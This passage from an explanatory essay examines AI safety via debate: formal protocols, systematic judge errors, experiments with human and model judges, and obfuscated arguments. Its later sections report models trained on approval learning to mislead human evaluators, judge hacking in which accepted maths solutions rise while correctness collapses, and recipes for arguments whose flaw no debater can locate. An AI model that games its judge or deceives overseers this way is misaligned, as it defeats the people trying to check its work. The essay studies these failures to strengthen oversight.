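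These constants are not optimized. Replacing the proof's fairly loose bound on the verifier's sampling error with Hoeffding's bound gives the same guarantee with a sixth of the answers, about 3.3 million. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* confirms that the protocol is correct with a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This version uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those if in doubt.

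One person working full time, at a minute per answer, would need about 28 years to give even 3.3 million answers, and those would settle only one challenge. The honest debater is guaranteed only a 3/5 chance of winning a single debate. Raising that to 99% by majority vote takes up to 231 debates, any of which may end in a challenge.

A fairer comparison is with running the program directly and asking a person each time it consults the oracle. One such run gives the right answer with probability above 2/3, so the protocol saves human effort only when the program asks millions of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that a developer could get a training label for a whole contract by showing people a small, fixed number of its sentences. But the verifier would have to show each disputed sentence to millions of people, while asking directly about every passage in a 1,000-passage contract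 would take only 1,000 answers. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a verifier can check a million-step computation by reading 23 bits, but it avoids this repetition only because every bit it reads is exact.

A developer with access to 500 qualified lawyers could shorten the procedure. If the oracle is a random member of that group, and each member's answer is fixed, asking all 500 once shows exactly what share gives each answer. This makes the verifier's work feasible, but an honest Alice would have to predict the result to within about one vote.

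Alice's task may be harder than the verifier's. An honest model that predicts 77% where the true share is 75% loses as soon as Bob challenges it. The theorem assumes that both debaters can estimate human answers as precisely as they like by simulating them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption may overstate the power of AI systems, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

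In practice, developers train a reward model, an AI model that learns to predict human judgments from a limited number of examples, and use its predictions instead of asking millions of people. A reward model can output a probability directly, so developers don't need to estimate it by sampling answers. But if its prediction for a question is wrong, it will be wrong every time, so developers have replaced random errors with systematic ones.

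### How a 1% error rate becomes 100%

The stochastic model does not treat a mistake that most people share as an error. If three quarters of people wrongly believe that a sound study is flawed, the correct number for Alice to state is 75%. The 2023 paper lists as an open problem whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong on some limited set of queries. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a model in which the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and nobody knows which questions those are.

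A small ε is not reassuring by itself because the debaters influence which questions the judge sees. Suppose a lawyer would answer 100 of 10,000 possible questions about contract wording incorrectly, and all 100 concern liability caps that depend on a definition in another document. The lawyer is right 99% of the time on randomly chosen questions.

Alice is defending a contract that exposes the client to unlimited liability. She divides "this contract is acceptable" into smaller claims so that the only false one is about a cap of this kind. Bob notices and directs the debate to that claim, as an honest debater should, because all the others are true. The lawyer then approves the cap and Alice wins. If she can do the same with every bad contract, the lawyer is wrong in 100% of the debates about them.

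Alice can do this even if the errors do not cluster. If they are scattered at random and she has 500 ways to phrase the false claim, the chance that the lawyer would misjudge at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. She still has to know which one, but the 2023 theorem assumes that both debaters can predict human answers, and she could use that ability to find out.

Rephrasing questions, as Chen and colleagues suggest, could help a great deal against scattered errors, provided that Alice does not choose the phrasings. If the verifier picks nine phrasings at random and each has an independent 1% chance of misleading the lawyer, the chance that most of them do so is about one in 80 million. Rephrasing does not help with the liability caps, because there the lawyer has misunderstood the law rather than the wording.

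Some biases can cause harm even if no debater exploits them. In a comment on debate research, Irving gives two conditions for safety. First, the full computation, in which people answer every question, must give safe results despite their errors. Second, training with debate must produce behavior that matches that computation. Systematic bias can violate the first condition, in which case even a perfect debate protocol reproduces a bad result. Irving's example is automated safety research, where many organizations plan to use scalable oversight but people tend to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work.

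### Letting Bob overwrite some answers

Irving's remedy gives Bob, the debater who attacks the claim, a limited power to change the judge's answers. Before the debate, Bob chooses a classifier R that may mark at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ. Whenever the judge answers a marked question during the debate, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

Suppose a program asks one question about each of 1,000 studies and accepts a claim if more than half of the studies support it. Let μ be the uniform distribution over these questions and let ε be 1%, so the judge may be wrong about ten studies and Bob may overwrite ten answers.

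| Studies that really support the claim | The judge's count after up to ten errors | Count after Bob overwrites ten answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 495 | 505 | 495 | The false claim fails |
| 600 | 590 | 580 | The true claim passes |
| 505 | 505 | 495 | The true claim fails |

In the first row, Bob is honest and corrects the judge's ten errors. In the other two rows, he is dishonest and replaces correct answers with wrong ones. The rule therefore protects against false claims but also rejects true claims that rest on a narrow margin. Irving states that, for debaters with unlimited computing power, Alice can win in equilibrium if and only if she has an argument that survives errors in an ε-fraction of the answers.

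A true claim is certain to pass only if its argument still holds after a fraction 2ε of the correct answers are replaced with wrong ones, because the judge may already be wrong on a fraction ε and Bob can then spoil another ε. An argument that needs every answer to be right cannot pass, so the rule does not work for a contract in which every passage must be acceptable.

This drawback may be acceptable in fields where conclusions rest on judgment. Li and colleagues see reason to distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments if it is very sensitive to single pieces of evidence, such as an argument for a claim that 50 of 99 papers support. However, their 2026 protocol still assumes an oracle that gives one exact yes-or-no answer to each query, so it doesn't handle the judge's systematic errors.

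The equivalence also depends on unlimited computing power. To correct the judge's errors, Bob has to know where they are and describe them all with one classifier. If his computing power is limited, he can do this only when the errors follow a pattern he can describe efficiently. Irving expects that something useful can still be proved for debaters with limited computing power, but he is not confident.

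A list of every marked question could be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a snapshot of Bob, named Cliff, at the start of the debate and using it as the classifier. To find out whether a question is marked, the verifier asks Cliff and then resets him, much as it resets the prover in a rewindable proof. The verifier also checks on a random sample of questions from μ that Cliff does not mark too many. This takes no human time, because it uses Cliff's decisions and not the judge's answers. Cliff has to decide in advance how to treat every question that might come up. Irving would prefer to build him up gradually as the debate proceeds, but does not yet know how, because different branches of an argument can lead to the same question.

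### Which questions the error rate covers

In the example of the 1,000 studies, errors were measured on exactly the program's questions. Irving points out that the rule is misleading until someone specifies μ, and that there are at least two candidates for μ, with very different consequences.

One option is to measure the judge's error rate on a natural distribution of questions, such as those lawyers receive in ordinary practice. Developers may not know this distribution precisely, though they could test lawyers on typical cases. But trained debaters may converge on strange questions, and most of these could be among the 1% of ordinary questions that lawyers get wrong. The judge would then be wrong in most debates without the overwrite rule. The rule would let Bob correct all of those answers, but it would also let a dishonest Bob falsify just as many in a debate about a true claim.

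The other candidate is the induced distribution, which consists of the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Developers can always observe it by running the debaters, but they have to assume that the judge is rarely wrong on questions chosen by systems that gain from the judge's mistakes. This distribution also changes during training, so an error rate measured early may not hold later.

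With either distribution, the value of ε remains an assumption. In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how any experiment could verify it when many of the questions have no known correct answers. Irving suggested that in some cases a larger team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, and comparing these with the ordinary judge's answers gives some idea of ε if μ is known. Otherwise, he suggested, developers can raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task and then lower it a little.

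The first approach finds only the errors that more effort corrects. If the larger team disagrees with the judge on 12 of 1,000 questions and is right each time, the judge's error rate on that sample is at least 1.2%. The rate is higher if the team shares some of the judge's mistakes, as a team of optimistic safety researchers might. The second approach measures how much overwriting the task can tolerate, not how often the judge is wrong. Irving called it not "amazing" but expected developers to set many safety parameters this way.

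Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, objected that a single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a chosen direction. The model could include manipulation by treating everything a debater has said as part of the question, but then tests on neutrally worded questions would not measure the relevant error rate.

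Wei Dai's other objection concerns true claims. Dai replaces the human judge with a halting oracle, an imaginary black box that correctly determines whether any program eventually stops, and takes μ to be the uniform distribution over all programs. Alice claims that a particular program T stops but cannot prove it without the oracle. The answers relevant to T concern a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can mark every one of them and stay far below the limit. Alice then loses even though her claim is true and the oracle never errs. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was and asked whether Bob really chooses the classifier after seeing the question. Irving replied about how to set ε but did not address the analogy.

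In the version with Cliff, the debate starts with a question and the snapshot comes afterwards, so Bob sees the question before the snapshot. The objection also applies to human judges. If lawyers in a country answer ten million questions a year and a debate about one contract draws on 1,000 of them, that is 0.01% of the total, so a Bob who may overwrite 1% of the answers can change all 1,000.

Using the induced distribution does not solve this if the distribution covers questions from many debates, because Bob can use his whole allowance on the current debate. Making him choose which answers to overwrite before he sees the question would stop him from targeting it, but an honest Bob would then have to know all of the judge's errors in advance. Developers could instead measure errors separately for each debate, as in the example of the 1,000 studies, so that Bob could overwrite only ten answers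 in 1,000. But this requires a much stronger assumption about the judge, since it must hold in every debate, including one that Alice has steered toward the liability caps.

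## What experiments show about human and model judges

Debate works only if the judge is right more often than not when an able debater defends the truth. Experimenters test this using questions with known answers. One capable debater argues for the right answer, another argues for a wrong one, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks between them. In most of these experiments, nobody has trained the debaters to win, so the results show how judges handle fairly ordinary arguments. A few researchers have trained a model to win its judge's approval and measured whether correctness rose along with approval.

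### Stories the judge has not read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue for the answers, in one or two turns, to judges who lacked full access to the story. They reported the two-turn result in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used stronger human debaters. The judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy, but debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

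Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that optimizing the debaters to be persuasive helped further. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the debaters and also calibrated the judge. Calibration mattered because an AI judge in earlier work had believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time, as Julian Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. With the calibrated judge, debate was still the only protocol in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

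All of these judges lacked information, which is different from lacking skill. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) ran debates on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of equal or lower ability judged. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could see an article containing the answer. Judges did better with debate than when they answered alone without the article, but no better than when they were given the article. A tool also confirmed whether each quotation came from the text. This is close to the formal verifier's ideal check, since it takes little computation and is never wrong.

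Hidden-text tasks can therefore show that opponents reveal relevant evidence, but we learn little from them about judges who can read the whole text and still can't follow the argument.

Missing information may nevertheless be a realistic handicap. If AI systems outperform people mainly because they know more, then a judge who hasn't read the story is a reasonable stand-in for a person overseeing such a system. The quotation tool, however, is unrealistic. If a debater says that courts in some country rarely enforce a certain clause, the judge can't confirm that by searching a text unless a source the judge already trusts contains the relevant facts.

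### One adviser or two

Most of the positive results compare debate with consultancy, and small changes to consultancy can reverse the conclusion. A judge who sides with a lone adviser 90% of the time, whatever the adviser says, would be right in 50% of cases if the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. If the adviser instead picked its own answer and was right 80% of the time, the same judge would be right in 74% of cases. A debate protocol with 65% accuracy would beat the first version of consultancy and lose to the second.

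*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to try this with real people. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, assessed 121 factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the advisers and debaters. It had reference sources to cite, and the judges could ask it questions. Each protocol ran for 448 sessions.

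Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy, again with an adviser who was wrong half the time, lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For skeptical judges, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

The consultancy figure combines sessions in which the adviser was right, where judges reached the correct answer about 84% of the time, with sessions in which the adviser was wrong, where they did so only 37% of the time. If judges responded the same way to an adviser who was right 90% of the time, they would be correct in about 79% of cases, well above the 70% they reached with debate. Consultancy would match debate if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. Many current models would exceed that on questions like these, so if the only aim is to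 get the most answers right, judges might do better with one good adviser than with a debate.

Developers who want a training signal need a judge who approves right answers much more often than wrong ones. By this measure, debate does better than consultancy on the same data. Under consultancy, judges accepted the adviser's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, a difference of 21 points. When the truthful side wins 70% of debates, the judge accepts a given debater's answer 70% of the time if it is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong, a difference of 40 points.

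Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment that let the adviser choose which answer to defend, a variant called open consultancy. Model judges were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right or wrong answer, so their approval did not indicate whether the answer was right. When an opponent argued the other side, judges did slightly worse if the chosen answer was right and much better if it was wrong.

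In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told human evaluators that a model was usually but not always correct. None of the simple oversight protocols they tested across two studies had an overall advantage, although in one study, evaluators shown arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong. They also reanalyzed earlier data that had made simple protocols look better. The human evaluators in that earlier work probably knew things that the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

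### When the judge can see everything

Part of the gap that oversight has to bridge is a difference in skill. Experimenters study this difference by letting a weaker model see the whole problem and the proposed answer. On such tasks, including mathematics and logic, Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone. They suggested that part of the reason might be that models get much more training in answering questions than in judging debates.

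*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models and a tougher baseline. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In the debate condition, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and neither model had to argue against its own assessment. The baseline, open consultancy, had no critic. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers.

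| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
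| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

In the top three pairings, most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected barely changed. The bottom two changes are not distinguishable from zero.

The difference in ability between debater and judge does not explain which pairings benefited from debate. It is about nine points in both the third and fourth rows, yet only one of those judges improved. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Both conditions failed in the two pairings without a benefit. With only five pairings, this explanation is a hypothesis, but it is plausible,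 and developers can test for both conditions before relying on a judge. The formal verifier meets the second condition by definition, because it always carries out the check.

In the same experiments, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference and a single critique gave most of the benefit, which fits the theory badly. The experiments support having an independent critic but provide no evidence for the long recursive debates that the PSPACE theorem describes.

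Results also vary with the judge. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ran debates on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness. Judges with greater general ability did better, while debaters' success stayed constant as the debaters became more capable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports model-only simulations in which one model questioned another about hard academic problems. The answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

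In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, without hiding any text from the judges. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is about as good as guessing.

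### People who start out wrong

Debate may help human judges more than model judges. Carro and colleagues also recruited 507 people and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic. Among participants who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Among those with a lone adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is encouraging evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but the judges' final accuracy was not clearly better than chance. The percentages correspond to 53 correct answers out of 92 after debate, and 92 coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. In a variant where people read a debate on one question and then answered a related one, accuracy after the debate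 was similar, at 58.4%, and not significantly better than chance.

The way a debater presents a case also affects verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge a debate between two AI systems about who committed the crime in a detective story the judges had not read. In most of the debates, the researchers had changed how one side presented its argument but not the evidence in the story. This shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the right person.

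The researchers kept an altered debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the shift may be smaller in ordinary debates. But it could be larger with debaters trained on human verdicts or arguments tailored to individual judges, and this experiment used neither.

The altered presentation swayed some judges less than others. The 30% who could later say which side had received it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the rest. Judges who based their written explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Instructing judges to focus on such evidence might therefore help, and would be inexpensive to test, but Liu and colleagues did not try it.

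### Training a model against its judge

In the experiments so far, the debaters' behavior stayed fixed. Training changes it, because a model rewarded for winning approval learns to do whatever wins it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with human evaluators. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training models on people's judgments. They concluded that training with an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. As a control, they trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Evaluators were often unsure about correct answers because the explanations were unconvincing, so with judges like these completeness fails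 as well as soundness.

AI judges are just as vulnerable. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding them when a fixed AI judge approved their solutions. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and no debater argued against the solution. The table shows the smaller model's results on problems outside the training set, before training and after 150 steps.

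| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Average accuracy never rose by more than four points during training in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge, while the judge's approval rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. Training the smaller model on the correct answers brought no clear gain either, so the judge does not explain the lack of improvement. But that control model's accuracy stayed at 32%, so rewarding the judge's approval did cause the collapses in the first two rows. Accuracy fell less with a better judge. These models are very small, and a judge that accepts half of all solutions at the start leaves a lot of room for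 error.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 models and competition-style mathematics problems to test whether adding a critic improves training with a weaker judge. A model trained on the judge's approval without a critic reached 72.6% accuracy and then got worse, although its reward kept rising. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

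The stability matters more than the two-point gain. When nobody knows the correct answers to a task, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training. A method whose accuracy stays at its peak is much safer to use on such tasks. Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. Adding a round in which the first model replied to the critic partly made up for this weakness. This is better evidence for longer debates than Elasky and colleagues found, though one rebuttal is still far from a recursive protocol.

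Without a cap on critique length, the critic soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a length cap can also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

In another experiment, a critic was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, as determined by the correct answers. The critic learned slowly, even though a model trained only to classify the solutions learned to do so well, so being able to recognize the truth was not enough to convince the judge. In the formal models, an honest prover with enough computing power always has a way to convince the verifier, but here a capable model had trouble finding one.

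### Right on average, wrong on particular questions

On an optimistic reading, even modest accuracy is enough, because taking the majority verdict over repeated debates amplifies any advantage over chance. Accuracy of 70% would then be more than enough, and 58% would be enough with more repetitions.

These results can be read as discouraging because the formal definitions apply to each question separately, whereas the experiments report averages. Repeating the protocol removes only random errors, and an average accuracy of 70% doesn't show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic.

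Liu and colleagues come closest to answering that question, because they used only four stories with 369 judges. The judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference may come from the order, the stories or both. Either way, judges did worse than chance on the two stories combined in which the truthful side spoke second. If 41% were the rate for a single debate, a majority of 101 independent judges would reach the right verdict only about 3% of the time.

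The voting results from Carro and colleagues are too imprecise to show whether judges who see the same debate tend to make the same errors. Individual human judges were right 61.3% of the time. When the study combined their verdicts into 72 group decisions, a simple majority was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time. If the judges' errors were independent and every question equally hard, majorities of three would be right about 67% of the time. If judges who saw the same debate always agreed, voting would leave accuracy at 61%. With only 72 groups, the margin of error includes both 61% and 67%.

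For AI judges, the same researchers found no significant gain from enlarging a panel from three models to seven. Whether the models differed did matter. When panels of seven discussed a debate, the accuracy of mixed panels rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while that of panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be chance.

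## Debaters with limited computing power and flaws that neither can find

Even a judge who correctly assesses every point the debaters raise will reach the wrong verdict if neither of them points out the false step in an argument. The 2018 model rules this out by giving both debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the moves that expose a lie. A real AI debater has to find them with the computing power its developers can afford.

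*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) explains that researchers had hoped debate would work even if the debaters had limited computing power. A trained model might have compact ways of thinking about problems whose full explanation in human terms is astronomically long, and two such models could explain only the disputed parts to a judge. The paper concludes that this was too optimistic. If the honest debater's computing power is limited, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with its own resources. Limiting debaters to polynomial time shrinks the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, which is NP with a verifier that may flip coins. Debate can still save the judge a great deal of reading, but it can no longer establish conclusions whose proofs are too long for the debaters to write down.

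### A transcript, an objection and one check

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked within that limit and asked how little the judge has to do. Besides the protocol for noisy judges, their 2023 paper has a simpler one for an oracle that gives one definite answer to each query. In the simpler protocol, Alice claims that a program of T steps, some of which are human judgments, outputs yes, and Bob disputes this.

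1. Alice writes out the complete transcript, with the result of every step. Where the program asks for a human judgment, she writes down what she predicts people would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he considers wrong and to the earlier results on which it depends.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and checks the step, putting one question to a person if the step is a human judgment. Alice wins if the step is correct, and otherwise Bob wins.

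If Alice is honest, every step passes. If she isn't, Bob runs the program himself and compares the results. The first entry that differs from his must be wrong, because everything it depends on is right. Under these conditions, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, since any transcript that ends in the wrong output contains a wrong step, and extra computing power can't help Alice avoid that.

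If a computation takes T steps and each question to a person is l bits long, an honest debater needs time proportional to T log T. The verifier needs time proportional to l log T and at most one human answer. Going from a million steps to a trillion multiplies the honest debater's time by two million but only doubles the verifier's.

For open-ended tasks, Alice first gives a solution and a justification for it, such as a plan for reviewing the caffeine research and reasons why the plan is sound. The work counted in the theorem then includes checking the solution but not finding it.

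The drawback of this protocol is that people must be able to check each of the T steps. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain that a debater who wrote software would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. They call this a significant sacrifice. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post had proposed a similar procedure, in which both sides write up their full arguments and then quote from each other's. One of the researchers replied that this was close to how they imagined running debate in practice, but that it works only for arguments short enough to write down.

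### What a model knows but cannot explain briefly

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) extends the theory to models that know more than they can explain in a reasonable number of human steps. It keeps the human oracle, O, and adds a second oracle, D, which represents what the AI debaters have learned. Each oracle can now answer yes, no or "I don't know". D knows every answer that O knows, and others as well. For example, a person may not know whether a long contract contains a loophole, while a model that has read a million contracts recognizes one immediately.

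People could reproduce any single answer from oracle D by following a longer program that consults only oracle O. A cost function gives the length of that program.

Suppose an argument takes 10,000 machine steps, each of which consults D once, and people need 10,000 steps of their own to justify each of D's answers. Written out in human steps, the argument has 100 million steps. At 20 words a step, the machine version is 200,000 words, about the length of two novels. The human version is two billion words, and the 2023 protocol requires Alice to write all of it for a single training example.

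Such gaps can be large even if people need only polynomially more steps than the machine. Squaring turns 10,000 steps into 100 million, and cubing turns them into a trillion. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and whatever the AI system does are both computations, so people should need at most polynomially more steps than the machine. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept this argument against the claim that some AI reasoning has no human-checkable form at all, but it doesn't rule out gaps of this size.

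The thesis also guarantees less than it seems to, because checking a neural network's arithmetic one multiplication at a time would prove only that the network outputs yes, not that yes is right. To justify the answer, people might have to return to the evidence the network learned from. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that the human version of an argument could be about as long as a language model's entire training data, while the model has learned shortcuts that take very little time.

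### Why recursion seems to help

The judge needs only one path through the 100 million steps, so writing them all seems wasteful. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the obvious shortcut. Alice writes out the 10,000 machine steps, and Bob names one he considers wrong. Alice expands only that step into its 10,000 human steps. Bob names one of these, and the verifier checks it. Alice has written 20,000 steps. With three levels of 10,000 steps each, she would write 30,000 steps of a trillion-step argument.

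This works only if Bob knows which machine step to name. In the 2023 protocol, he found the error by comparing Alice's entries with answers he could work out himself. Now D may answer "I don't know" to all 10,000 queries, while Alice writes yes or no beside each. Suppose 9,999 of her entries are right and one is wrong. Bob may be certain for other reasons that her conclusion is false, but he can't tell which entry is wrong. He can expand any one entry into human steps to check it, but if he picks one at random, Alice wins 9,999 debates out of 10,000. To be sure of finding the wrong entry, he has to expand them all, which takes 100 million steps and cancels the saving.

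Alice's argument is an obfuscated argument, meaning that both debaters know it contains a flaw but neither can locate it. Li and colleagues note that this problem arises even between debaters with equal computing power, as long as that power is limited.

### A composite number with no factor in any interval

In the example above, Bob could find the flaw with enough patience. In some cases from cryptography, even a very patient Bob would fail, because proving that a number has factors can be easy even when finding them is very hard.

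The number 8,633, which is 89 times 97, shows how this is possible. By Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by an odd prime n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁸⁶³² by 8,633 leaves 7,020, so 8,633 is not prime. A computer can find this remainder with 13 squarings and a few doublings, and the calculation doesn't reveal the factors 89 and 97. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of this idea, quickly identifies composite numbers with hundreds of digits.

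Let N be the product of two secret random primes of about 300 digits each. Alice claims that N is prime. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test and see that this is false. If N is not prime, it has a factor between 2 and √N, so Alice splits that range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false, and Bob must choose which to dispute. Alice then splits the half he chose in the same way. After about 1,000 rounds, only one candidate is left, and the judge divides N by it.

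If Bob always chose the correct half, he would find a factor of N after about 1,000 choices, so any efficient strategy for winning this debate is also an efficient method of factoring. If Bob has to guess, his chance of still being on the correct path after 100 guesses is about one in 10³⁰. Once he leaves that path, everything Alice says is true and she wins. The prime-counting debate has the same weakness for large ranges.

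The example assumes that no efficient algorithm can factor the product of two large random primes. Nobody has proved this, although the security of RSA encryption depends on it. AI has settled enough old problems in 2026 that the assumption is worth checking against recent results:

- In September, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number, as Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The achievement came from coordinating computing capacity and not from a new algorithm, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026).
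- In November, Google DeepMind's agents found cheaper attacks on RSA keys of 1,024 bits, about 309 digits. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure, Kovacs (2026) wrote in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.
- At the end of November, rumors spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast way to factor. The result behind at least some of them was an Anthropic paper about a different family of problems, involving structured lattices, and its algorithm needs a quantum computer. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, could not rule out the other rumors but had no specific information to support them.

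As of early December 2026, nobody has published an efficient way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could do it with an algorithm known since the 1990s, but nobody has built one.

If factoring became easy, other problems could take its place. A cryptographic hash function condenses an input of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. There are more possible inputs than outputs, so at least two inputs must share an output, but nobody knows how to find such a pair for the functions in common use. Alice could claim that no such pair exists and split that claim into smaller ones, much as she did with the factors of N.

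### Physics problems and human debaters

Barnes and Christiano used the factoring example as an illustration and did not expect it to cause trouble in a real debate. Bob can make a good argument from the test result and a proof that the test is reliable. He might convince the judge that this proof is much easier to check than a search for factors, so Alice's failure to find a mistake in it counts for more than his failure to find one in her argument. The judge could even check the whole proof.

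Their concern came from experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. To keep the judges less expert than the debaters, the researchers accepted as judges only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

At first, dishonest debaters used simpler tactics, such as making an ambiguous statement and deciding later what it meant. The researchers responded by having a teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement, answer questions about its meaning. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Irving recalls that Barnes found and fixed a series of such problems until the team reached one they could not fix. A dishonest debater would present a complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that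 there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater would answer that an opponent who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim F:

1. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true. She claims "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. If A is false, her first claim is false. If A is true, her second claim is false. Either way, exactly one of the two is false, and Bob can't tell which.
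2. To defend either claim, call it P, she picks another such statement, B. She claims "if B, then P" and "if 'if B, then P' is true, then P". When P is true, both of these are true. When P is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B.
3. She repeats step 2 for as long as she likes.

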